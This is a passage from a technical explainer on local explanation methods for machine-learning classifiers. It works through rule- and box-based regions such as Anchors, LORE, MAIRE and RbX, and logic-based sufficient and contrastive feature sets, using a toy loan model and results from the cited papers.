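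Anchors therefore needs numerical features sorted into bins. If we cut each range into quarters, the rule "income from 0.75 to 1 and savings from 0.5 to 0.75" has a precision of 1 and covers 6% of the square. If we cut each range in half instead, the rule "income and savings both at least 0.5" also has a precision of 1 but covers 25%. If savings of exactly 0.5 fell into the lower half, though, no combination of halves would reach a precision of 0.95, and there would be no anchor. The Alan Turing Institute lists such arbitrary thresholds among the method's limitations.

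Like a global sensitivity, an anchor depends on who the bank's customers are. If all of them had savings between 0.3 and 1, an income of 0.8 would keep the approval with probability 0.98 and would be an anchor by itself, so the explanation would no longer include savings.

### Searching by repeated sampling

With dozens of features there are too many rules to try, and nobody can calculate the exact precision of even one rule for an arbitrary model. Ribeiro and colleagues build rules up one condition at a time:

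1. Start with an empty rule, which every input satisfies.
2. Form candidates by adding one condition that is true of the case.
3. Estimate each candidate's precision by generating inputs that satisfy it and running the model on them.
4. Keep the ten candidates with the best precision and return to step 2.

Adding a condition to a rule can never increase its coverage, so the search can drop any rule that covers less than the best anchor found so far. The search ends when no candidates remain.

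The estimates in step 3 use a technique from the study of multi-armed bandits, the problem of finding the best-paying slot machine in as few plays as possible. The program keeps a confidence interval for the precision of each candidate. It uses its next runs on the candidate with the best estimate and the rival whose interval has the highest upper end, and stops when the rival can be better by at most 0.1. It therefore wastes few runs on clearly bad rules. Before it accepts a rule as an anchor, it keeps sampling until the lower end of the rule's interval is above 0.95. The explanations in the paper each took between a few seconds and a few minutes.

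The anchors sometimes revealed faults in a model. On data about people released from prison, one anchor for predicting rearrest included being male and black, and Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that using the model for bail decisions would be unfair. For a system that answers questions about pictures, the anchor for the answer "dog" was the word "What". The system also answered "dog" when asked what floor the picture showed.

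### Do anchors help people predict a model?

Ribeiro and colleagues trained three kinds of model on each of three datasets, covering census income, reoffending and loans. Anchors correctly predicted the model's output for 93% to 99.7% of the new records that satisfied them, depending on the dataset and model. LIME's linear explanations, applied to every record however far from the one being explained, were right for 66% to 81%.

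Anchors achieved this precision by sacrificing coverage. The average anchor applied to between 1% and 29% of the records. When the researchers restricted LIME to its highest-confidence predictions, with a cut-off chosen to match the precision of anchors, LIME covered about twice as many census records as anchors did but fewer than half as many loans. Users could not have chosen that cut-off in practice, because choosing it required the test data.

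They also ran a study with 26 students who knew some machine learning. The students saw one or two explanations, then predicted the model's output for new records, answering "I don't know" unless they were very confident. These are the results for census income:

| What the students had seen | Correct when they answered | Records they answered | Seconds per record |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 54.8% | 79.6% | 29.8 |
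| One LIME explanation | 68.3% | 89.2% | 28.5 |
| One anchor | 100.0% | 43.1% | 13.0 |
| Two LIME explanations | 89.9% | 78.5% | 37.8 |
| Two anchors | 87.4% | 62.3% | 10.5 |

After one anchor, the students answered less often, took less than half the time and made no mistakes. After two explanations, anchors no longer had an advantage in accuracy over LIME. On the reoffending data, the advantage appeared only after two explanations. Students gave about 98% correct answers after one explanation of either kind, but after two they gave 96% with anchors and 73% with LIME. Anchors improved speed more consistently than accuracy, and they made students more willing to say they didn't know.

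Anchors are least useful for cases near a decision boundary. The model estimated a 0.57 probability that one man in the census data earned more than $50,000, and almost any change to his record would have altered the prediction. His anchor needed nine conditions, including his race, occupation and an age between 28 and 37. Such a rule shows that the decision was close, but it applies to hardly anyone else. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that a linear explanation may be more informative for such cases.

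### Rules without fixed bins

In *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018) take the thresholds from a decision tree instead of fixing them beforehand. Their method, LORE, uses a genetic algorithm that starts with copies of the case, repeatedly mixes and alters them, and keeps those that stay close to the case. The algorithm runs once to find inputs with the same prediction and once to find inputs with a different one. LORE then trains a small tree on both groups. The path the case follows through this tree becomes the rule. Among the paths that lead to the other class, those with the fewest conditions that the case fails become counterfactual rules.

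In their example, a bank refuses a loan of 10,000 to an unemployed 22-year-old without a car. The rule that explains the refusal is "age at most 25, no job, amount above 5,000". One counterfactual rule is that a clerk with a car would get the loan.

These rules describe the tree, which only approximates the model. In the experiments, the tree's predictions matched the model's on 96% of the cases the researchers wanted to explain, but on only 59% of the counterfactual inputs they built from the tree's rules. LORE's counterfactuals are therefore much less reliable than its rules, and someone using one as advice should run the model on it first.

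Because the sampling is random, the same case can also get a different rule on each run. Guidotti and colleagues explained each case ten times and measured how far the rules used the same features, on a scale from 0 to 1. For one kind of model trained on German credit data, LORE scored 0.82 and Anchors 0.32. Rasouli and Yu, in *EXPLAN*, attribute much of the difficulty to the choice of sampled inputs. Random noise can produce unlikely inputs because it doesn't preserve the links between features, while a genetic algorithm may produce inputs that are too similar. Their method selects a varied set of inputs, with equal numbers from each class, and then trains a tree.

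In *MAIRE*, Sharma, Reddy and colleagues (2020) use boxes as rules, with a lower and an upper limit for each feature. They search for these limits directly, without a tree. For a network trained on the census data, one box contained high-school graduates aged 18 to 43 with a capital loss of at most 1,291. It covered 35% of the records, and the network predicted an income of $50,000 or less for 95% of those.

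Finding the largest box that contains no input with a different prediction is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast for every problem with many features. MAIRE therefore searches for a good box, not necessarily the largest. The number of points inside a box jumps whenever an edge passes a point, so it has no slope that could guide the search. Sharma and colleagues replace these jumps with smooth curves and move the edges in the direction that increases coverage. If precision falls below the target, the search also tries to raise it. Their smooth estimate of coverage was accurate, but on the census data their estimate of precision was typically off by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. They call the differences insignificant, which is hard to accept for precision. However, the search uses an exact count to decide whether the box meets its precision target.

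### Cutting along the boundary

The edges of a box always run parallel to the axes, while the boundary of the loan model slopes. In RbX, short for region-based explanations, Lemhadri and colleagues use sloping cuts:

1. The user chooses an interval of predictions that count as the same. For a classifier, this can be everything on the same side of the threshold.
2. RbX takes a set of realistic inputs, such as the training data, and keeps those whose predictions fall outside the interval.
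3. It moves each of these inputs in a straight line towards the case until it reaches the edge of the region with close predictions.
4. It picks the resulting edge point nearest to the case and estimates the gradient there by changing each feature slightly.
5. It makes a flat cut through this point at right angles to the gradient, so that the cut just touches the edge. The side containing the case is called a half-space.
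6. It discards the edge points that the cut has removed, including the one it passes through, and repeats steps 4 to 6 with those that remain.

The polytope is the overlap of all the half-spaces. For each feature, RbX then reports an escape distance, which is how far that feature alone must move for the input to leave the polytope. A short distance means the feature is important. If the model ignores a feature, the slope along that feature is zero at every cut, so changing it never takes the input out of the polytope and its escape distance is infinite.

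For the loan applicant, the first cut passes close to the nearest refusal, where income is 0.726 and savings are 0.344. It follows the line

0.344 × income + 0.726 × savings = 0.5

Savings have to fall by 0.19, or income by 0.40, to cross this line. In the model, the bank's decision changes when savings fall by 0.1875 or income by 0.30. The model's boundary curves away from the line on both sides, so the first cut leaves some refused applicants in the polytope. Later cuts remove more of them and bring the distances closer to the true values.

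RbX is more useful where changing one feature has no effect. Lemhadri and colleagues illustrate this with the product of two features, either of which can be negative. The case is (0, 0), where changing one feature alone leaves the product at 0. Products between −0.5 and 0.5 count as close, and the nearest points on the edge of that region are (±0.71, ±0.71). The cut through (0.71, 0.71) is the line where the two features add up to √2, and the four cuts form a diamond. Each feature's escape distance is therefore √2, about 1.4.

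The escape distance of 1.4 correctly shows that the feature matters in combination with the other, but it isn't the distance at which the prediction changes. At (1.4, 0) the prediction is still 0, so raising one feature alone by 1.4 doesn't change it. The region with close predictions has four arms that extend along the axes forever, and the diamond cuts them off.

The credit-scoring test shows the same effect in a realistic model. Lemhadri and colleagues trained a small decision tree on 1,751 records from the HELOC data and explained its prediction of "Bad" for one applicant. No change to just one feature could turn this into "Good". RbX gave two features finite escape distances: 2.5 for an external risk score and 0.58 for the number of months since the last credit inquiry. The tree does predict "Good" if both rise, the risk score from 61 to above 63.5 and the number of months from 0 to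 above 0.5.

SHAP's attributions depended on the reference applicant. It gave the age of the oldest account an attribution of 0 with one reference and −0.08 with another, although the tree treats both references identically. LIME gave some weight to all six features in the tree, but in 46 of 1,000 repetitions it ranked a feature that the tree doesn't use above one that it does.

Lemhadri and colleagues also tested whether RbX finds the relevant features in four artificial formulas, using 1,000 cases for each. RbX found more of the relevant features than LIME, SHAP or the gradient, and missed some only in the formula where one feature determined which others mattered. They didn't test how well the polytope matches the true region in any of these experiments. They also prove nothing about that match and leave it to future work.

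### The largest box with one prediction

Dandl and colleagues return to boxes because people can read them as a list of ranges. An interpretable regional descriptor is the solution of this problem:

maximise coverage(B), subject to precision(B) = 1 and the case lying in B

B is a box with a range for each numerical feature and a set of allowed values for each categorical feature. As in RbX, the user decides which predictions count as the same. The main difference from Anchors is that the required precision is 1 instead of 0.95. In the loan model, a required precision of 0.95 would allow a box from 0.41 to 1 in both features, covering about 35% of the square. But the bank would refuse the applicants near the box's lower corner, where the score is 0.17.

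Their main example is a 22-year-old woman who applies for €4,000 to buy a car. The model rates her a moderate risk and the bank refuses. This table shows how far her details could change without altering the rating:

| Feature | Her value | If only this changes | If all may change together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | female | either | either |
| Savings | little | any | any |
| Purpose | car | any | any |
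| Age | 22 | 19 to 75 | 19 to 22 |
| Job | skilled | any | skilled or highly skilled |
| Housing | rent | any | rent |
| Checking account | moderate | little or moderate | little or moderate |
| Amount | €4,000 | €2,127 to €8,424 | €4,000 to €5,389 |
| Duration in months | 30 | 6 to 44 | 26 to 33 |

Every combination from the last column is supposed to keep the rating, so the box contains many "even if" statements. For example, she would still be a moderate risk even if she had more savings and a highly skilled job. Reading only the third column can mislead, because her age makes no difference by itself but the box stops at 22. A box that excluded men could be a sign of discrimination, though Dandl and colleagues point out that one including both sexes doesn't show that the model is fair.

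Two theorems relate the ranges to the relevance of the features. A box is maximal if extending it along any feature would include an input with a different prediction.

- If a box is maximal, a feature that the model doesn't use has its full range. Otherwise, someone could extend the box along that feature without changing any prediction.
- If a box has a precision of 1, a feature that can change the prediction of the case by itself doesn't have its full range. Otherwise, the box would contain the input with that change.

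The converse of each theorem is false. For example, suppose the bank refuses an applicant with no income and no savings. One maximal box covers every income, with savings below 0.25. Income has its full range in this box, even though the bank's formula uses it. Another maximal box covers every level of savings, with income below 0.25. Someone who saw only one of these boxes could easily misjudge which feature matters.

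### Several correct boxes for one case

For the approved applicant, income may range over [0.5, 1] if savings stay at 0.5, and savings may range over [0.3125, 1] if income stays at 0.8. The box that combines these ranges includes some refused applicants, as the previous section showed, and has a precision of 93%. One of the ranges must be narrowed to exclude them.

One box excludes the lowest savings and keeps both features in [0.5, 1]. Another excludes the lower incomes and keeps income in [0.8, 1] and savings in [0.3125, 1]. Both boxes are maximal, as is every box between them whose lower corner lies on the boundary. The first box is the largest, with a coverage of 25%, while the second covers 14%. But an applicant who expects to spend some savings and keep the same income would learn more from the second.

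The largest box isn't always unique. For the applicant with no income and no savings, every maximal box covers exactly 25% of the square, so coverage gives no reason to prefer one. Sharma and colleagues saw a similar problem in their experiments, where MAIRE could return either a tall box or a wide one. It found the larger, but they note that it could just as well have found the other. A single box therefore reflects a choice between features, which a person who sees only that box can't detect.

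### Comparing four ways to find a box

Dandl and colleagues first narrow the search by changing one feature at a time, as in an ICE curve, to find limits for each feature. Any box with a precision of 1 must lie within these limits, for the same reason as in their theorem about relevant features. They then adapt three older methods.

MaxBox starts with the widest box and looks for a point in it with a different prediction. In the loan model, this could be the refused applicant with income 0.55 and savings 0.35. Raising the lower limit for income above 0.55, or the one for savings above 0.35, would exclude that applicant. MaxBox tries both, repeats the step on each resulting box, and drops any branch that can't beat the best box so far. PRIM also starts wide, but peels thin slices off the sides until only one prediction is left, then adds back any slices that don't bring in a different prediction.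 MAIRE starts from the case and grows the box outwards.

All three can go wrong where they have no data. A post-processing step therefore generates new points, removes slices that contain a different prediction, and adds slices that seem safe. The benchmark applied each method to five cases from each of six datasets, with four models per dataset, and used Anchors with a precision of 1 for comparison. These are the averages when the methods started from the training data:

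| Method | Maximal, before post-processing | Maximal, after | Model runs, before | Model runs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxBox | 6% | 41% | 184 | 55,769 |
| PRIM | 18% | 39% | 184 | 46,070 |
| MAIRE | 4% | 41% | 184 | 68,126 |
| Anchors | 16% | 40% | 26,402 | 94,448 |

The percentages show the share of boxes that counted as maximal when the researchers checked them against newly generated points. No method was best overall. Before post-processing, MaxBox had the highest precision, while PRIM had the greatest coverage but included points with different predictions. Post-processing improved both precision and coverage and made the methods much more alike. It took about 57,000 extra model runs on average, which is practical for a small model on tabular data but not for a large one that takes a second per run. Even after post-processing, fewer than half of the boxes were maximal, and the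 theorem about unused features applies only to maximal boxes.

### What random points miss

All these methods check only a finite number of points in a region. Suppose a search for the loan applicant ends with a box from 0.49 to 1 in both features. The score at its lower corner is 0.2401, which is too low for approval, and the bank refuses about 0.08% of the applicants in the box. A random sample of 100 applicants from the box would include no refused applicants 93% of the time, and a sample of 1,000 would include none 46% of the time. If n random points all keep the prediction, we can be 95% confident only that the prediction changes in less than about 3/n of the box.

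An error of 0.08% may not matter to a bank, but it matters more if someone is deliberately looking for the exceptions or if the explanation is supposed to be a guarantee. Ruling out exceptions requires a proof that covers every point in the box, and a later section describes programs that can produce one.

More features make the problem worse. If each of 30 features may take 90% of its possible values, the box covers only 4% of all inputs. If each may take half of its values, the box covers about one input in a billion and will almost certainly contain no training points other than the case itself. Generating new points inside the box helps measure its precision, but more features also mean far more directions in which to extend it. No dataset in the benchmark by Dandl and colleagues had more than 18 features. For larger problems, they suggest that users fix the features they don't want to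 change.

A surrogate model, such as LIME's linear model or LORE's tree, can also miss an entire boundary. *EXPLORE* (Heinrich, Krapf and Miethaner, 2024) gives an example with a network that classifies the health of a fetus as normal, suspect or pathological from five measurements. A method called ROLEX finds the training example from another class that is nearest to the input, and samples the area between them. For one fetus, it found the boundary in that direction but missed three others nearby. Slightly fewer contractions would have changed the prediction to "pathological", but the explanation did not show this. The paper reports that such problems affected more than 17% of the 426 test cases with ROLEX and more than half with LIME.

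Their alternative, EXPLORE, describes all the boundaries near the case with flat pieces instead of sampling. The description is exact for a ReLU network, which consists of linear pieces, and for smoother models it is an approximation that users can make as close as they like. EXPLORE needs access to the network's weights, so a bank could use it on its own model, but an applicant who can only submit applications couldn't.

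### Regions where an explanation stays valid

The regions so far describe where a prediction stays the same. Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024) look instead for the region in which an explanation remains accurate, in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*. For an explanation that also predicts a score, such as LIME's linear model, they define its fidelity at an input z as

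fidelity(z) = 1 − | model's score at z − explanation's score at z |

The trust region is the largest cube centred on the case in which fidelity never falls below a chosen threshold.

For the loan applicant, the gradient gives the explanation "0.40, plus 0.5 times the change in income, plus 0.8 times the change in savings". Its error is exactly the change in income times the change in savings. If fidelity must be at least 0.99, each feature can move by up to 0.1. If it must be at least 0.75, the minimum used in the paper's main experiments, each can move by up to 0.5. However, the bank's decision can change once both features move by 0.128. A trust region can therefore be smaller or much larger than a stable region, depending on how much error the user accepts. A minimum fidelity of 0.75 seems too loose for a loan decision, since it allows an error of 0.25 when the applicant is only 0.15 above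 the bank's threshold. The two kinds of region coincide if the "explanation" is just the model's prediction for the case, repeated for every input.

The search tests a cube by sampling points in it. If it finds none with low fidelity, it tries a larger cube, usually twice as wide, and samples only the part it hasn't tested yet. If it finds a low-fidelity point, it tries a size between the last cube that passed and the one that failed. The simplest version samples evenly. Another version first scatters a few points, then samples more densely around those with the lowest fidelity, where a violation seems most likely.

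Dhurandhar and colleagues prove how reliable these tests are. With Q evenly spread samples, the chance of overestimating the lowest fidelity by more than ε is at most

exp( −Q × share of points whose fidelity is within ε of the lowest )

The guarantee gets stronger quickly as Q grows, but it is weak if the worst points occupy a tiny corner, like the refused applicants in the loan box. The share in the formula is also unknown, so the researchers estimate it from the samples.

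They tested the search on an artificial function with a known answer. With 1,000 features and 10,000 samples per cube, all the versions came within about 10% of the true width and took between 0.6 and 14 seconds, while a general-purpose optimiser took almost five minutes. With ten features and only ten samples per cube, the adaptive version returned an average half-width of 0.142 instead of the true 0.1, so it had accepted cubes that contained violations.

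One explanation can serve all the cases inside a trust region, which reduces the number of model runs needed. On the HELOC data, sharing LIME explanations this way avoided about 80% of the runs. To achieve this, the researchers counted a case as covered if the most important 60% of its features lay within the region. Cases inside a region had explanations modestly more similar to that of the case at the centre than cases outside did. On average, a case inside shared 85% of its five most important features with the central case, compared with 77% for a random case outside.

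The width of a trust region also helps to compare explanation methods. LIME's regions were usually wider than SHAP's, because SHAP typically matched the model exactly at the case being explained but became inaccurate at a shorter distance from it. For one HELOC applicant, though, LIME's fidelity was below 0.75 even at the case, so LIME had no trust region, while SHAP did.

### Merging local rules into a summary

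A rule for one case usually covers a small part of the possible inputs, but a few well-chosen rules can cover much more. Ribeiro and colleagues generate anchors for many cases, then repeatedly pick the one that covers the most records not yet covered. For a model of reoffending, a single anchor covered 4.8% of the records on average, while ten chosen this way covered about half.

Sharma and colleagues do much the same with boxes. If several boxes apply to a new case, a majority vote decides its class, so the list of boxes works as a simple classifier. On three datasets, their lists covered more new cases than lists built from LIME or Anchors, with fewer explanations and a smaller loss of precision. Guidotti and colleagues leave merging LORE's rules to future work.

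Three boxes describe most of the loan model's approvals:

- Income and savings are both at least 0.5.
- Income is at least 0.71 and savings are at least 0.36.
- Savings are at least 0.71 and income is at least 0.36.

These rules cover 82% of the approved applicants and no refused ones. The first covers 62%, and each of the others adds 10%. Further rules would add less and less, because each new box has to fit into a smaller gap between the existing boxes and the curve. A short list therefore summarizes the typical approvals well but the borderline cases poorly, and borderline applicants are the most likely to want an explanation.

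Rules can also contradict each other if their precision is below 100%. The approval rule "both features at least 0.41" has a precision of 95%, and the refusal rule "both features at most 0.55" has a precision of 98%. Someone whose income and savings are both 0.5 satisfies both rules. Ribeiro and colleagues consider such conflicts unlikely, since each anchor is precise and their selection method favours rules that overlap little. If a conflict occurs, they recommend alerting the user and perhaps raising the precision target. Conflicts are impossible only if precision is exactly 100%, and testing a finite number of random points cannot establish that for a continuous region.

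## From 2018: sets of features proved sufficient for a prediction

A proof can rule out exceptions, which sampling can't do. A program that has the model's formula can reason about many inputs at once, just as a person can see that an income below 0.25 always leads to a refusal without testing thousands of applicants. In 2018, two research groups began to explain predictions this way. Both looked for sets of features that guarantee a prediction whatever values the other features take.

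### Sufficient and contrastive sets

Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, took the idea from the logic of yes-or-no functions. An implicant is a list of conditions that guarantees the answer "yes", and it is prime if removing any condition would lose the guarantee. Their example is a university that judges applicants on four facts: whether they have work experience, are applying for the first time, passed the entrance exam and have good grades. For a student with all four, there are three prime implicants:

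- work experience and good grades
- work experience, a first application and a passed exam
- a first application, a passed exam and good grades

With work experience and good grades, for example, she would get in even if she had applied before and failed the exam.

Shih and colleagues find these lists by converting the classifier into a decision diagram, a flowchart that tests one feature at a time and always reaches the same decision as the original. One of their classifiers predicts a US congressman's party from 16 votes, and its diagram has 630 nodes. For one Republican, they found 30 prime implicants, the shortest with nine votes. The approach's weakness is that a diagram can grow exponentially with the number of features.

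In *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) write the model as a set of constraints instead of using the diagram. They then query a solver about it, a program that either finds values that satisfy all the constraints or proves that none exist.

The definition works for any classifier. If x is the case, f the model and X a set of features, X guarantees the prediction if

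for every input z: if z has the case's values for all features in X, then f(z) = f(x)

A sufficient set of features guarantees the prediction, but no longer does if we remove any of them. Researchers call it an abductive explanation (AXp) because abduction means reasoning from an observation to something that would explain it.

A second definition covers the question "why not that?" A set Y can change the prediction if

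there is an input z that has the case's values for all features outside Y, and f(z) ≠ f(x)

Changing only the features in a contrastive set (CXp) can change the prediction, but not if any one of them keeps its original value. A contrastive set is less specific than a counterfactual because it lists the features that have to change but not their new values.

The loan applicant with income 0.8 and savings 0.5 has just one sufficient set, which contains both features. Income alone isn't enough, because the bank would refuse someone with an income of 0.8 and no savings, and savings alone aren't enough for the same reason. Each feature is a contrastive set by itself.

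For an applicant with income 0.2 and savings 0.1, either value alone guarantees a refusal, so there are two sufficient sets with one feature each. The only contrastive set contains both features, because the bank won't approve the loan unless both change.

### Freeing one feature at a time

Ignatiev and colleagues find a sufficient set with a simple deletion algorithm:

1. Fix every feature at the case's value.
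2. Free one feature, so that it can take any value.
3. Ask the solver whether any input with the remaining fixed values gets a different class.
4. If there is one, fix the feature again. If the solver proves that there is none, leave the feature free.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until every feature has had a turn.

This takes one solver query per feature. A single pass is enough because freeing more features only adds to the inputs the solver has to search, so a feature that had to stay fixed earlier would still have to stay fixed later.

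For the loan applicant, the solver finds a refusal at an income of 0 when income is free, and at savings of 0 when savings are free, so both features stay fixed, whichever is tested first.

For the student, the explanation depends on the order in which the algorithm frees the features. If it frees work experience first, it keeps the other three features. If it frees grades first, it keeps work experience, the first application and the exam. If it starts by freeing the first application or the exam, it keeps work experience and grades. All three explanations are correct, but a student who saw only the second might conclude that her grades didn't matter.

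To use the algorithm on a neural network, we must express step 3 as equations. Ignatiev and colleagues write the input of each ReLU as a − b, where neither number is negative and a yes-or-no variable forces one of them to be 0. The output is then a. The rest of the network is linear, apart from a final step that doesn't affect which class is predicted. The whole network can therefore be handled by solvers for mixed-integer linear programming, which combines linear equations with yes-or-no choices.

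### Why each kind of set determines the other

A complete list of the sufficient sets for a prediction determines all of its contrastive sets, and vice versa. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) derived this in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* from a 1987 result by Raymond Reiter about diagnosing faulty systems.

The link is the hitting set. A set hits a collection of sets if it shares at least one member with each of them, and it is a minimal hitting set if it would miss one of them after losing any member. The theorem says that the sufficient sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive sets, and the reverse. The proof is short:

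1. Suppose X guarantees the prediction but misses some contrastive set Y. We could then change the prediction by varying only Y, while every feature in X kept its value. That contradicts the guarantee, so X must hit every contrastive set.
2. Suppose instead that X doesn't guarantee the prediction. Some input then agrees with the case on X but gets a different class, so the features outside X can change the prediction. If we remove features from that group until we can't remove any more, we are left with a contrastive set that X misses.
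3. The sets that guarantee the prediction are therefore the same as the sets that hit every contrastive set. Their minimal members must also be the same, and these are the sufficient sets.

The reverse works the same way. If changing the features in Y can change the prediction, Y must include a feature from every sufficient set, since otherwise some sufficient set would stay fixed and guarantee the prediction. If changing them can't change the prediction, the features outside Y guarantee it, so they include a sufficient set that contains no feature from Y.

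We can therefore use the student's three sufficient sets to work out how she could lose her place. The five contrastive sets are the pairs of features that include work experience, grades or both. The only other pair is the first application and the exam, and changing both of those would leave her admitted.

The theorem applies when "that" means any other class. With three or more classes, someone may ask why they didn't get a particular one, and then the exact match no longer holds. Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025), in *Why this and not that?*, propose a different definition for such questions, based on comparing the causes of the two outcomes.

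The theorem also lets a solver list every explanation by switching between the two kinds of set and using those already found to avoid repeats. Ignatiev and colleagues did this in 2020 for boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. On German credit data, the average applicant had 59 sufficient sets and 67 contrastive sets, and finding them all took about 17 seconds. On another lending dataset, the average was about two of each, found in a tenth of a second. The contrastive sets were usually smaller, and many contained a single feature.

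One-feature contrastive sets are especially informative, because the feature must belong to every sufficient set. In one experiment, a boosted-tree model separated real handwritten digits from computer-generated ones. Many of the one-feature contrastive sets were pixels at the edge of the picture. The generated pictures often had a few grey pixels there and the real ones seldom did, so the model had learned to detect a flaw in the generator.

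A complete list of sufficient sets can show whether a sensitive feature matters to a prediction. A bank could give an applicant one sufficient set that leaves out race even though another includes it. By the theorem, a feature that appears in no sufficient set appears in no contrastive set either, so changing it can't help change the prediction.

Marques-Silva and colleagues use this notion of relevance to criticise Shapley values. The example in an earlier section had the weakness of treating class numbers as quantities. Marques-Silva (2024), in *Logic-Based Explainability*, avoids this with a small tree that predicts a number from three features. If the first feature is 1, the prediction is always ½. In one such case, the first feature's Shapley value is 0, and the other two features have values of −0.06 and −0.25. The 0 is correct because learning the first feature raises or lowers the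 expected prediction depending on the order in which the features are learned, and these changes cancel. But a reader who took 0 to mean "irrelevant" would dismiss the only feature that guarantees the prediction.

### The first experiments on neural networks

In 2018, Ignatiev and colleagues experimented with networks that had one hidden layer of 10, 15 or 20 neurons. They trained the networks on 12 datasets with 9 to 32 features and allowed 30 minutes on a laptop to explain every record in a dataset.

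They also looked for the sufficient set with the fewest features, which the deletion algorithm may miss. This search starts with an empty set and uses the solver to find an input with a different prediction. Any sufficient set must include at least one of the features that changed in that input. The program therefore picks the smallest set that includes a feature from every group of changed features found so far, and runs the solver again. When the solver finds no more counterexamples, the current set is a smallest sufficient set. The number of rounds can grow exponentially.

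These are averages per record for five of the datasets:

| Dataset | Features | Size, deletion | Seconds | Size, smallest | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional votes | 16 | 4.6 | 0.13 | 3.5 | 0.25 |
| Breast cancer | 9 | 5.2 | 0.20 | 4.9 | 0.41 |
| Heart disease (cleve) | 13 | 8.6 | 0.32 | 7.9 | 5.14 |
| Hepatitis | 19 | 11.4 | 0.06 | 9.4 | 2.89 |
| Back pain | 32 | 19.3 | 0.85 | not finished | – |

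On the hepatitis data, finding the smallest set took almost 50 times as long as running the deletion algorithm and gave a set with two fewer features. The search for smallest sets didn't finish in time on three of the 12 datasets. Ignatiev and colleagues concluded that the deletion algorithm is usually the better choice.

Across all the datasets, the deletion algorithm kept 60% of the features on average, and for some records it kept them all. Explanations were much shorter for the votes data. For the Republican whose shortest explanation had nine votes under the Bayesian classifier, the explanations for four separately trained networks had only three to five. Ignatiev and colleagues suggest that the networks may generalise better. The two explanation methods were applied to different models, so these results are of little use for comparing the methods.

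Pictures were much harder. The researchers trained networks with 15 or 20 hidden neurons to tell apart two handwritten digits, such as 1 and 3, in 784-pixel pictures. Finding one sufficient set took 53 seconds on average, and the set contained 64% of the pixels, or about 500. The solver never found a smallest set within an hour.

The order in which the algorithm freed pixels visibly affected the explanation. When it went from the top left to the bottom right, it removed the top of the picture and kept the bottom. When it started with pixels far from the centre, it kept the middle, which looked more sensible. Even then, no explanation for the digit 1 followed the shape of the digit. The strokes of a 1 often fit inside those of a 3, so the explanation also has to fix dark pixels where a 3 would have ink. Ignatiev and colleagues accept that the explanation from the top-left order is logically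 correct but gives a person no reasonable hint of why the network chose that digit.

### Which models are easy to explain

The deletion algorithm is only as fast as its solver, and the solver's task depends on the model. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), Barceló, Monet and colleagues compared three kinds of model that take yes-or-no features: decision diagrams that test each feature at most once on any path, which include decision trees; perceptrons, which are linear models with a threshold; and ReLU networks.

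| Question | Decision diagrams | Linear models | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this set guarantee the prediction? | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| Can changing at most k features alter it? | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Do k features or fewer guarantee it? | NP-complete | fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many inputs with these fixed values get a "yes"? | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

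"Fast" means in time polynomial in the size of the model. For an NP-complete problem, a program can quickly check a proposed solution, but nobody knows a fast way to find one in every instance. For a coNP-complete problem, a program can quickly check a counterexample. Computer scientists believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems would stay hard even with an instant solver for NP problems, and that #P-complete counting problems are harder still.

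On every question, networks are at least as hard as linear models and trees. Which of those two is easier depends on the question. Finding the smallest set is easy in a linear model, because how much changing one feature can weaken the prediction doesn't depend on the other features, so it is enough to keep the features that can weaken it most. It is harder in a tree, where features matter in combination. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that these results settle which models people find easier to understand.

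*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) describes a method for decision trees. For every path to a different class, the method lists the features on which the case disagrees with that path. These features would have to change for the case to follow the path, so the lists that contain no other list are the contrastive sets. A minimal hitting set of the lists is a sufficient set. In one example from the paper, a case passes five tests in a tree, but two of the five features are enough to guarantee the result. Giving the whole path as the explanation would therefore include three unnecessary conditions, and in other trees the number can be arbitrarily large.

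The loan model is also easy because more income or savings never turns an approval into a refusal. To test whether the fixed features guarantee an approval, we only have to set the free features to 0 and run the model once. Marques-Silva describes a similar algorithm for all such monotonic classifiers.

He also argues that hard problems are often manageable in practice, because modern solvers routinely handle logical formulas with millions of variables. Solvers could explain random forests with thousands of nodes, although finding even one sufficient set is hard in theory. For neural networks, the limit in 2022 was still a few tens of neurons.

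Deciding whether a feature such as race appears in any sufficient set can be harder than finding a sufficient set. *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (2022) shows that this problem is in NP for monotonic classifiers and in Σ₂ᵖ for random forests and neural networks. The problem can be solved quickly for decision trees, but *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* (2025) shows that, even for these trees, deciding whether some sufficient set contains a whole group of features is NP-complete, and counting the sufficient sets that contain a given feature is #P-complete.

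### Large sets, impossible inputs and exact values

An explanation with 500 pixels is too long for anyone to use, but a short one can also be uninformative. In the loan model, every approved applicant has the same sufficient set, income and savings, because the bank would refuse anyone with 0 in either. Someone who barely qualifies gets the same explanation as someone with the maximum of both. The definition ignores how far a feature has to move to change the prediction, which would distinguish the two applicants. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) therefore limits how far features can move, as the next section explains.

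The definition also covers every possible input, however unlikely. Income isn't sufficient for the approved applicant because of hypothetical applicants with an income of 0.8 and few or no savings. If all the bank's customers had savings of at least 0.35, the score at an income of 0.8 would never fall below 0.28, and income would be a sufficient set by itself. In 2024, Marques-Silva reviewed a proposal to infer such limits from data and search only the inputs that satisfy them. This makes explanations shorter, but the guarantee depends on the limits being right. For example, the bank would still refuse a customer with an income of 0.8 and savings of 0.3.

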